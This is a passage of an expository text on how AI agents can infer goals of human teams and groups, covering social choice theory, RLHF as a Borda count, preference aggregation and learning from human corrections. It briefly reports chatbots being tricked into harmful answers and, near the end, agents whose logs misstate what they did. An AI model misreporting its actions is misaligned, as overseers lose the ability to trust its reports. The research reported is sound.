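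The model also assumes that the team plans efficiently, and the researchers noticed that its inferences could go wrong if the human stood still for a few extra steps. People in real teams pause, and some prefer to leave most of the work to others.

### Telling teammates from rivals

The gem study assumes that the human and the robot are on the same side. Shum and colleagues instead wanted to infer who was cooperating with whom, using a game with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hunter can catch a hare alone for 1 point, but catching a stag takes at least two hunters, who split 20 points. The first catch ends the game, so a hunter who takes a hare can end the others' chance of catching a stag.

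Their program considers whether all three hunters work together, two form a team, or each acts alone. It assumes that teammates plan as one agent and that a hunter outside the team makes the best move for himself, given what he expects the others to do. It then compares these possibilities by how likely the hunters' actual moves would be under each one.

In nine scenes, 37 people rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The program's answers were close to theirs whether the scene contained a team of three, a team of two or no team. Both the people and the program often needed only one move to make a judgement. In one scene, a hunter seemed to be following another towards a stag, then turned back for a hare, and both the people and the program stopped treating the two as a team.

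People were sometimes quicker than the program to see cooperation. In one such scene, giving the program a higher starting probability of cooperation brought its judgements closer to theirs. An agent that copied this tendency would agree with human onlookers more often, but it might also be quicker to see cooperation where there is none, for example by mistaking people running from the rain for dancers.

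Teams were fairly easy to spot in the game because hunters had to meet at the stag. A simple rule based on who was moving towards the same place might also have worked, and Shum and colleagues planned harder tests that this rule would fail. The amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of people, so the method suits small groups.

### Inferring a plan from a meeting

Teams often decide what to do by talking, and a record of the discussion contains many ideas they later drop. Kim, Chacha and Shah (2013), in *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings*, asked 23 pairs of people to plan a rescue after a radioactive leak, using only text chat. The pairs had to send robots, medical crews and a mechanic to different rooms, and a robot had to inspect each room before a person could enter. The researchers gave their algorithm the goal of the rescue, and it had to infer each pair's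 plan from the chat, out of more than 10<sup>12</sup> possibilities.

It assumes that there is a final plan and that each message mentions some of its steps, with occasional mistakes. A plan that obeys the rules starts out about 22,000 times as probable as one that breaks them. The algorithm then searches for plans that would explain the messages. These were the results with and without the rules:

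| What the researchers measured | With the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the final plan that it found | 92.2% | 88.8% |
| Dropped ideas that it left out | 71% | 68.2% |
| Pairs of actions that it put in the right order | 85.8% | 73.4% |
| Average | 83.0% | 76.8% |

Knowing the rules mostly helped to infer the order of the steps, since people rarely say that the robot goes first when everyone knows it must. The weakest result was on ideas the team had dropped, 29% of which ended up in the inferred plan. An agent that carried out such a plan could send a medical crew to a room the team had decided to skip.

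The algorithm was poorly suited to detecting when people changed their minds. It ignored the order of the messages, so a correction such as "Oops I meant" counted no more than the mistake before it. The researchers tagged the actions in each message by hand, but didn't record whether the writer was suggesting, accepting or rejecting them. They also assumed that each team had reached an agreement.

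### When one member's goal looks like the team's

People who follow a leader may not share the leader's goal. Bratman's account in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008) is restricted to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, so it covers two people out walking together but not a school trip led by a teacher. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the United States funds a graduate student's rocket research in order to win the space race. The student contributes to that goal but cares only about a career and paying the mortgage.

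An agent can easily overcount the evidence for a team's goal if it treats the members' actions as independent. Suppose it thinks a team is equally likely to want space for a new film or a lower storage bill, and each of the five members does something that is twice as likely if they want the space. If they acted independently, the odds that the team wants the space would rise to 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. If the producer had told the other four what to do, the agent would have only one piece of evidence, which would raise the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, and would only be about the producer's goal. The other four might not share that goal, and might stop working towards it when the producer was away.

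### Silence and apparent agreement

A team member who says nothing may agree, disagree or not have read the message. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a similar problem with software agents that ran a simulated evacuation. A team of 11 agents normally exchanged about 100 messages per run, although reporting every start and end of a plan would have taken about 2,000. The monitoring system therefore had to infer what agents were doing while they were silent. Representing the whole team in a single structure made this fast, but the system could no longer accurately track some failures of coordination, in which a member may be doing something different from the rest.

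People can honestly say they agree and still mean different things. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging a program. The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, but the lead meant an older system called Lua-Torch. The conversation contains no sign of disagreement, and both would say they agreed if asked.

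Liu and colleagues have a model read a team's conversation and write multiple-choice questions, which the members answer separately. If two members choose different answers, they may have a disagreement they hadn't noticed. In 18 real meetings with 43 participants, a small model trained for this task found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they hadn't voiced. The method might also reveal a member who knew they disagreed but kept quiet, if they answer honestly.

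They also tested nine general models on 300 artificial conversations with planted disagreements, with simulated members answering the models' questions. GPT-5.4 did best. About 45% of the questions it was scored on revealed a planted disagreement, and together they uncovered 58% of the disagreements. When it had to list the disagreements from the conversation alone, these figures fell to 30% and 36%. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to private information that never comes up in the conversation. A stronger model could ask better questions, but it still couldn't find that information in the transcript.

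### Goals that change during a long conversation

In a long conversation, the agent also has to work out which decisions still hold. Suppose the producer moves the film's deadline from Friday to Wednesday, and two of the other four members reply. On Gilbert's account, the team doesn't share the new deadline until everyone agrees to it. Other philosophers think one member can change a plan when circumstances require it. Either way, a member who missed the message will keep working towards Friday.

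*Grounding Collaborative Agents in Group Cognition* (Tan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could work out from a team's messages what members had decided, who had accepted responsibility for what, and where misunderstandings might cause trouble. Each model wrote its findings as a brief for an agent about to join the team. The brief had to distinguish an offer to help from an accepted task, and could not treat a missing reply as either agreement or ignorance. The test used 1,351 requests about artificial histories of teams in manufacturing, finance, healthcare and technology.

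The nine models covered between 15% and 53% of the points the researchers were looking for, with half credit for points that lacked some detail. All of them were better at describing what had already happened than at identifying problems ahead. A good brief has to connect messages that may be far apart, such as one that changes the deadline and another based on the old one.

GPT-5.4-mini covered 33% of the points when it searched the messages step by step, following replies to see whether people had accepted a proposal, and 25% when it was given the full conversation. *GroupMemBench* (2026) also found that leading memory systems did very badly on conversations among several people, and that a simple keyword search matched or beat most of them. It attributes this to how these systems process messages, which loses information such as who was replying to whom. An agent may then remember that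 somebody wrote "fine by me" but not whether they meant Friday or Wednesday.

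## Inferring what a group wants when its members disagree

An agent that remembers exactly who wrote each message may still find that the members of a team want different things. It then needs a rule for combining their goals, and reasonable rules can give opposite answers from the same evidence.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose three colleagues agree that they should delete the old drafts on the shared drive only if storage costs too much and nobody needs the drafts. The agent knows exactly what each of them thinks:

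| | Does storage cost too much? | Are the drafts unneeded? | Delete them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bookkeeper | Yes | No | No |
| Editor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each colleague's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict each other. The agent should delete the drafts if it follows the majority's view of the reasons, but keep them if it follows the majority's view on deletion itself. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where most judges may find that a contract was valid and most may find that the defendant's behaviour would breach it, while only a minority holds the defendant liable.

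An agent that reasons from the majority's beliefs can even do something that every member opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They would do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Two of the three accept each of these premises, so the agent would buy the device. But each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice.

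The dilemma can also arise when a group answers the questions months apart. The team might decide in January that storage costs too much and in June that nobody needs the drafts. If someone asks the agent in September to tidy the drive, the two recorded decisions imply that it should delete the drafts, although at any point a majority would have voted against deleting them.

List and Pettit proved that majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. They considered rules that meet three conditions:

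- The rule accepts any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent and complete.
- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all questions alike, so the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way each time.

No such rule always gives a group a complete and consistent set of answers that includes everything the answers logically imply.

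A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. Majority voting works if an odd number of members can stand in a row, in the same order for every question, with everyone who says yes at one end and everyone who says no at the other. The group's answers are then the middle person's answers. Discussion may bring a group closer to this pattern. Otherwise the members could give one person the authority to decide, perhaps only when the majorities clash and with a right of appeal. They could also vote on the reasons alone and accept whatever conclusion follows. The agent can't tell which of these methods the three colleagues would accept, because the table records their opinions about the drafts but not about how the team should decide.

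### One reward function for people who disagree

Chatbot developers combine people's preferences on a much larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward function to all the comparisons, then train the model to produce answers that score well. They usually fit the reward function as if one Boltzmann-rational person had made every comparison.

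Suppose a film company with 100 employees has to decide what to do with its raw footage. Sixty employees rank deleting it (A) first, moving it to cheaper storage (B) second and leaving it on the drive (C) last. The other 40 rank B first, C second and A last. An agent asks them to compare pairs of options, showing each pair equally often, and fits a single reward function to their answers.

The result follows the *Borda count*, a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. With three options, a person's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. The averages are:

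- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

B comes first, although 60% of the employees prefer A to B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward function fitted in this way always ranks the options by their Borda count when the agent has unlimited, evenly sampled comparisons. The fitted function for the footage shows why:

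| Comparison | People who choose the first option | What the fitted function predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The function is wrong about every pair but right about each option's overall win rate. In both the data and the predictions, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The best fit always matches these rates and gives a higher reward to an option that wins more often overall, so B comes first. If the agent had never asked about C, it would have put A first. An option that nobody ranks first can therefore decide which of the others wins, which gives whoever draws up the list of options some influence over the result.

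Siththaranjan and colleagues call this a problem of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward function. In the footage example, the hidden context is who is answering. It could also be the day of the week, or the instructions that different groups of raters received. Hidden context does little harm if it affects all the options in the same random way, because the fitted function will then normally rank them by their average value. It causes problems when it affects some options more than others, as it does with deletion here.

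### How strongly people care

B isn't necessarily the wrong choice. Deletion may be a disaster for the 40 people who rank it last, or it may hardly bother them. The table gives two sets of invented values that fit the same rankings:

| | Value of A, B and C to the 60 | Value of A, B and C to the 40 | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 need the footage | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
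| The 60 badly want it gone | 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

If everyone always picks the option they prefer, the comparisons are identical in the two cases, so the agent cannot tell which case it is in, however much data it has. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons like these.

People's mistakes can help here, as they did with a single person. If the employees are Boltzmann-rational with β = 5, and their values run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, about 38% of their answers favour A over B in the first case and 70% in the second. A fitted reward function would rank the better option first in both cases.

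This doesn't always work, because very strong preferences look much like strong ones. Someone who would lose a week's work and someone who would lose a year's will both vote against deletion nearly every time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much a group can lose as a result. It defines *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best average value achievable for the group to the average value a method achieves, so a distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is lost.

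When each person makes only one comparison, they show that no method can have a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)

With β = 5, the limit is about 2.5, so for some groups even the best method achieves only about 40% of the highest possible average. As β approaches 0 and choices become nearly random, the limit falls towards 1, provided there are enough comparisons. So in the worst case, very consistent people are harder to serve as a group than erratic people.

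For large β, the distortion of ordinary RLHF is at least about twice the limit. An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* comes very close to the limit. It looks for an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no other would beat in a vote. Developers usually also require the trained model to stay similar to the original one. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under this requirement, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper bound if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently.

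These worst-case results don't show how much real users lose. They also assume that the aim is the highest average. In the footage example with error-free choices, Nash learning would choose A because A beats both of the others in a vote. A developer who picks one of these training methods is therefore also picking a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes this point about preference learning in general. It also notes that the candidates in an election are fixed, whereas a language model can produce a vast number of answers, and those it produces change as it learns.

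### Learning how far people differ

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a range of values for each option instead of a single number. In the simpler version, the model learns an average and a variance for each option. Deleting the footage would get a wide range because some people rank it first and others rank it last, while cheaper storage would get a narrower one.

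The researchers tested the method on a public dataset that combined two kinds of comparison. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the reward function had no information about which instructions each rater had followed. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in values for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. They explained only 53% for the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict without labels for it.

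They then used the ranges to make the model more cautious. People can sometimes write prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer that looks very helpful. An ordinary reward function trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of such prompts. A more detailed version of the new method preferred it for 13.4% when it judged each answer by the low end of its range, and was only two percentage points less accurate about which harmless answers were helpful. Without this caution, the figure was 32.1%, so the improvement came from using the low end of the range.

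Another rule for combining goals is to judge options by the low end of the range. This gives more weight to the people who would lose most, and for the footage it would probably favour cheaper storage. The company may want that, but the comparisons don't show it. The experiment also involved conflicting instructions instead of conflicting people, so it is indirect evidence about groups.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

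Majority voting at least gives a clear ranking in the footage example (A, then B, then C), but it doesn't always. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the agent picks, a majority prefers another.

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions, which in plain words are:

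- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking for the group, perhaps with ties but never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. The Borda count fails the last condition, because how members rank C can affect whether A or B comes first. The theorem holds even if the agent knows every member's ranking perfectly.

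Groups can still have a common preference, and some rules may still be better than others. Many disagreements have a structure that prevents cycles. If the question is how many months to keep the footage, each person probably has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it. With an odd number of people like this, majority voting always gives a ranking, and the winner is the median of their favourite numbers.

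One could also relax a condition. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that the last condition is unjustifiably strong and that modifying it removes the impossibility. This has some merit, because if the 60 people who want the footage deleted think cheaper storage is nearly as good, their opinions of the other options might help show that.

Arrow also assumed that the rule receives only rankings, but an agent that reads people's messages has more information than that. Suppose everyone grades the options as "excellent", "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", and the group ranks the options by their middle grade. With an odd number of people, this method meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But the grades need to mean the same thing to everyone. If people have very different standards for "terrible", the grades contain no more information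 than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies.

The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't remove the impossibility unless one can also compare the strength of different people's feelings. An agent may read that the editor would "hate" to lose the footage and that the bookkeeper is "sick of" the storage bills. It then has to decide how much of the bookkeeper's annoyance would outweigh the editor's loss, which it can't learn from either message.

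### Predicting the views of people nobody asked

Groups are often too large for everyone to answer every question. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested whether language models could predict the missing answers. The data came from a website where 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices, each between two proposals. The 67 proposals were taken from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Lula and Bolsonaro.

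The researchers trained six models on half of the participants to predict a person's choice from details such as age, education, location and political views. On the other half, the best model, Llama-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, and the next three about 70%. The models usually did better than a rule that assumed left-wing people always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. They could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which that rule can't do.

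Gudiño and colleagues measured the group's preferences by calculating how often each proposal won its comparisons, a form of the Borda count. They checked how well a small sample reproduced the results for all 267 people. A random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in the proposals' win rates. When the researchers added the choices that a model trained on those people predicted for another fifth of the participants, the figure rose to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised the figure by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

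A model that mispredicts a quarter or more of individual choices can still improve the estimate for a group, because its mistakes cancel out if they go in opposite directions. All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than those without. Their answers could also depend on the order of the proposals.

The researchers tested accuracy by comparing the predictions with choices people had already made, but participants had no opportunity to confirm or reject the predictions. The researchers imagine a system in which each citizen controls a personal agent that could vote for them, but say language models aren't ready for this. The sample consists of volunteers, so it doesn't represent Brazil. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a book chapter based on the study, reports results for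 the same six models, which are all now old.

### Writing statements for a group

Win rates work only for a fixed list of proposals. A group may want an option that nobody has written down yet, and a language model can write one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish and colleagues, 2023) combines this ability with voting theory. Its method takes people's opinions and produces a *slate*, a short list of statements that together represent the group.

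Suppose the film company wants five statements from its 100 employees, so that each statement stands for 20 people. The method works roughly like this:

1. It asks a language model for a statement that at least 20 people would strongly approve of.
2. It adds the statement to the slate and sets aside 20 people who approve of it.
3. It repeats this with those who remain, and accepts weaker approval when no statement gets strong approval from enough people.

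If the company has two camps of 60 and 40 people, and each camp agrees internally, the larger camp gets three statements and the smaller one gets two. The formal guarantee is that if the slate leaves everyone in a group of 20 below some level of approval, no other statement would have lifted all of them above it.

The guarantee assumes that the model judges people's approval correctly. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) shows how much the guarantee weakens when it doesn't. If the model's estimates of approval are up to 1 point off, and its statements are up to half a point worse than they could be, the guarantee weakens by 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 points and may cover only larger groups. On a scale with few levels, losing 2.5 points could make the guarantee worthless. The guarantee doesn't require members to approve the finished slate, so asking them how well the slate represents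 them would be a useful extra check.

A slate also leaves the decision open. If three statements favour deleting the footage and two favour keeping it, the employees know more about their disagreement, but the agent still doesn't know whether to delete it.

The *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is designed to write a single statement that everyone in a small group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Group members first write down their opinions on a social or political question. The system then drafts group statements, the members criticise them, and the system revises them. The researchers trained it to maximise the group's approval.

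The experiments involved 5,734 people from the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as more informative, clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided after using the system, but not after only sharing opinions. The statements also gave dissenting views a prominent place rather than reflecting only the majority's.

Here the members could object to a draft and see it revised, so they had more control over the result than the Brazilian volunteers. But approving a statement is different from authorising an action. All 100 employees might endorse "We should respect the work of past projects and keep our costs under control" and still disagree about the footage. The final statement also partly reflects how the discussion changed people's views. That may be a good thing, but an agent trying to learn what members wanted beforehand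 should look at their first answers.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that relatively few studies have tested how well language models do such tasks.

### People who are missing from the data

An agent can use a fair rule and still get the wrong answer if some people never took part. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. The company trains it on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

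In this example, low-income students are both undercounted and outvoted. Suppose they make up 40% of all applicants but only 20% of the customers, and that information about the grant is worth 10 points to each of them and −1 point to everyone else, whom it would annoy. The company could correct the proportions by giving more weight to each low-income customer's feedback. But the students would still lose the vote, 40% to 60%, even though mentioning the grant would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points to the average applicant. To avoid outvoting them, the company would need a rule other than majority vote.

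A rule that gives more weight to strong preferences also has a risk. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Using a model to predict the views of people the agent hasn't heard from may repeat the original bias. Gudiño and colleagues mention remote indigenous communities that are offline and so contribute little to the text that language models learn from. The model therefore has the least data about the people whose views the agent can't get any other way. At the film company, the same might be true of freelancers who work on location and rarely write in the team's chat. If the agent predicts their views from those of the office staff, it may report broad support for deleting footage that only the freelancers still use.

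### People who misreport what they want

People may also give false answers once they know how the agent will combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits this problem from the Borda count. In the footage example, B wins by 1.4 points to 1.2. If 21 of the 60 people who want the footage deleted pretend to like B least, B's score falls to 1.19 and A wins.

The other side can do the same. Suppose all 60 rank B last, and the 40 people who fear deletion respond by ranking C first. The scores are now 1.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 1.4 for C, so the agent leaves the footage on the drive, although all 100 people would have preferred cheaper storage. The agent has combined their answers correctly, but the answers no longer match anyone's real preferences.

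Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, when at least three options can win and people may have any preferences, every voting rule that isn't a dictatorship sometimes rewards a false answer.

The agent can do better when it knows more about what people could want. Suppose three colleagues want to keep the footage for 3, 6 and 12 months. If the agent takes the average, 7 months, the third colleague can get the 12 months she wants by asking for 27. If it takes the middle value, 6 months, she gains nothing by exaggerating. The middle value works because each colleague likes a period less the further it is from their favourite. The agent may have no similar scale for choices such as A, B and C.

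These results show that people can have a reason to misreport, but not how often they do. Many raters probably don't care enough about the outcome to misreport, or don't know enough about the others' answers. Five colleagues who share a drive may well care enough and know enough to do it.

### Conflicting requests to one assistant

An assistant that works for several people may not be able to hold a vote when they disagree. For example, a designer might tell it on Monday to delete some footage, and an editor might tell it on Tuesday to keep everything. Both requests are clear, but the assistant can't obey both.

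The simplest rule is to follow the most recent request, but this favors whoever speaks last. Holding a vote between each new request and the current plan is usually fairer, but it fails when the group's preferences form a cycle, like those of the three people who ranked the options ABC, BCA and CAB. If the agent starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C, but if it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. Whichever option is proposed last wins, so anyone who sets the order of the proposals can decide the outcome.

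A team could instead name someone to settle such conflicts. List and Pettit observe that companies implicitly give their directors this kind of authority, usually subject to appeal. The agent would then need to know who has the authority and over what. It can sometimes infer this from past conflicts, for example if the producer has always had the final word on storage. But people may have followed her because they agreed with her, and the agent can see her authority only when they disagree.

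The agent could also let people decide about their own files. This suits many requests, but Sen showed that giving people such rights can conflict with what everyone prefers. Suppose the editor and the designer each have an enormous folder. Each gains 1 point from keeping her own folder and loses 3 points if the other's is kept, because it slows down the drive. Each tells the agent to keep her own folder, whatever happens to the other. If the agent obeys both, each ends up with −2 points, whereas deleting both folders would have left each with 0. The agent could propose that they both delete their folders, but if it respects their rights, either can refuse.

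## Noticing and correcting a wrongly inferred goal

An agent that has inferred the wrong goal often discovers the mistake through a small event. Suppose the agent on the shared drive has concluded that the team member wants finished projects off the drive, and has moved twelve of them to an archive disk over the past month. She then moves one of them, Lighthouse, back to the drive without saying why.

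She may be correcting any of three things:

- *The goal.* She wanted the agent to remove duplicates and old drafts, and never wanted finished projects to leave the drive.
- *The plan.* She does want finished projects off the drive, but the archive disk is too slow, or the move broke the links between files.
- *A goal that is out of date.* She wanted Lighthouse off the drive last month, but the client has since asked for a new version.

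There is also a small chance that she moved the folder by accident. With invented numbers, the agent could reason like this:

| What is wrong | Probability before | Chance she moves Lighthouse back | Probability after | Chance she then leaves the other eleven alone for a week | Probability after the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| The plan | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
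| The goal is out of date | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.04 |

The correction tells the agent that something is probably wrong, but not what. What she does in the following week tells it more.

Each explanation calls for a different update. If the goal was wrong, the agent should lower the probability it gave that goal and reconsider everything it did because of it, which probably means bringing back all twelve projects. If the plan was wrong, the agent should keep its belief over goals, change what it believes about the archive disk, and find a better place for the other eleven. If she has changed her mind about Lighthouse, the earlier inference was right at the time and the other eleven can stay where they are. An agent that always assumes the goal was wrong would bring back eleven folders nobody needs, while one that always assumes the plan was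 wrong might move Lighthouse to a faster archive disk while she is working on it.

Some corrections give an agent no new information about the user's goal. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise commercial agents and found that the most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. One agent logged a click on July 4th but had selected July 9th. A user who fixes that date is only repeating what she wanted before, so the agent should check its own work for such errors before it revises its inference about her goal.

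### Learning from a push

Robots traditionally treat a push from a person as a disturbance. They give way, then return to the planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as evidence about what the robot should be doing. Their robot scores a path by adding up features, such as how low it stays or how far it keeps from a laptop, each multiplied by a weight. It doesn't know the right weights. When somebody pushes its arm, it bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, compares the features of the two paths, and adjusts:

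new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

Here α sets how much the robot learns from one push. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup, with a weight of 0 on staying low and a weight of 1 on keeping away from the laptop. Its planned path scores 2 for lowness and 5 for distance from the laptop. Someone pushes the arm down, and the new path scores 6 and 4. With α = 0.1, the weights become 0.4 and 0.9, so the robot carries the cup lower from then on. In a user study, learning from pushes led to better performance with less effort from the person.

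The second weight also changed because the arm drifted towards the laptop on the way down, although the person probably didn't mean that the laptop matters less. In a 2018 follow-up, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, the same group had the robot update only the feature that the person most likely meant to correct. Similarly, if the team member takes an active project off the deletion list and its folder happens to be huge, the agent on the drive shouldn't infer that she wants to keep huge folders.

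### When no goal on the list explains the correction

A robot that can only consider goals involving height and laptops will interpret every push as being about one of them, even if the person meant something else. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by having the robot estimate how well its possible objectives can explain a correction before it learns from it. If none of them explains the correction well, the robot learns little from it.

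The robot doesn't fix β, the measure of consistency in the Boltzmann rule, in advance, but estimates it from the correction itself. A simplified version for the drive shows why this helps. Four folders are on the deletion list, and the agent thinks the team member wants to protect either recent folders or small ones. The table gives the value of rescuing each folder under the two goals:

| Folder | If she wants to protect recent folders | If she wants to protect small folders |
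|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 3 |
| X | 3 | 4 |
| Y | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 1 |

She rescues Z. With β fixed at 1, she would do that with probability 0.01 under the first goal and 0.03 under the second, so an agent that started with even odds becomes 73% sure that she wants to protect small folders. But somebody picking at random would choose Z a quarter of the time, so both goals explain her choice worse than chance. If the agent rules out negative values, its best estimate of β is therefore 0, where both goals predict the same thing and its belief stays at 50%. She may have chosen Z for a reason unrelated to age or size, perhaps because it holds the only copy of a film the team made for a colleague's wedding.

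Bobu and colleagues demonstrated the method on a robot arm, with both demonstrations and physical corrections.

A low β can have other causes, such as a clumsy push or a careless click. Slips rarely repeat, so if she rescues Z again next week, the agent should suspect a missing goal. The check doesn't identify that goal. It can also miss the problem, because if the wedding film had been small, the agent would have been confident in the wrong goal.

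### How people find errors

All of this assumes that somebody notices the mistake. Zhou and colleagues had eight people each supervise an agent on five tasks, such as booking a trip, filling a shopping cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. People checked the result in all 40 trials, looked for the cause of a problem in 35, and made a correction in 33. They usually read through the agent's steps from the beginning, found the one that had gone wrong, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

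People missed an existing error in five trials. In two of them, the agent had booked a hotel that was slightly more expensive but had better transport links, and it wasn't clear whether that counted as wrong. Wrongly inferred goals will often lead to results like this, which work but differ from what the person would have chosen. In the other three trials, which involved the cooking game Overcooked, people saw that the outcome was odd, but they expected the agent to correct itself and overlooked the original mistake.

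In two more trials, people downloaded the agent's file and fixed it themselves. That was quicker for them, but an agent can't learn from fixes it doesn't see. It could learn something by comparing the file it delivered with the one the person ends up using.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end of a task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time, and one early mistake can spoil every later step. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a scheduler that weighs the time a check takes against the time people would spend tracing a mistake and redoing the work. In one example, five steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and each check, inspection and repeated step takes equally long. Once the first step is confirmed, the scheduler places checks after the second, third and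 fifth steps.

One study tested scheduled checks with 48 people on simulated tasks with planted errors. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with scheduled checks and 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks reduced task time by about 29% when the error came early, made almost no difference when it came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Even so, 39 of the 48 people preferred the scheduled checks.

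The planted errors were clear mistakes, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item, so the study is weaker evidence about goals that are only slightly wrong. The scheduler also measures only time. The researchers suggest requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. For permanent deletions, that is a better rule than any schedule based on minutes saved.

### Why some people step in and others don't

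Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent. People stepped in for three kinds of reason. Sometimes the agent had made a mistake or was stuck in a loop. Sometimes it was doing something they didn't want but might not have ruled out beforehand. For example, people asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and mentioned one only after they saw what the agent was choosing. And sometimes they took over because a page was too awkward for the agent, or to prevent a mistake. An agent that treats every takeover as evidence that it inferred the wrong goal will therefore misread a person who is only solving a captcha.

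The researchers also found four styles of supervision. Some people stepped in often and kept swapping control with the agent. Others made brief corrections early and handed control back. A third group stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves. A fourth group hardly intervened.

Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when someone would step in, which raised accuracy by 61% to 63% over the untrained models. People rated agents that used such predictions 36.8% more useful. But the researchers left hands-off users, whose silence is hardest to interpret, out of the training and test data.

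### Whether silence can count as approval

Suppose an agent is 70% sure of its inferred goal, shows the team member its plan and gets no reply. Assume that she never objects to a plan that fits her goal. The agent's new confidence depends on how likely she would have been to object to a wrong one:

| Who is silent | Chance of objecting to a wrong plan | Agent's confidence after silence |
|---|---|---|
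| Someone who checks closely | 80% | 92% |
| A hands-off user | 10% | 72% |
| Someone who hasn't opened the message | 0% | 70% |

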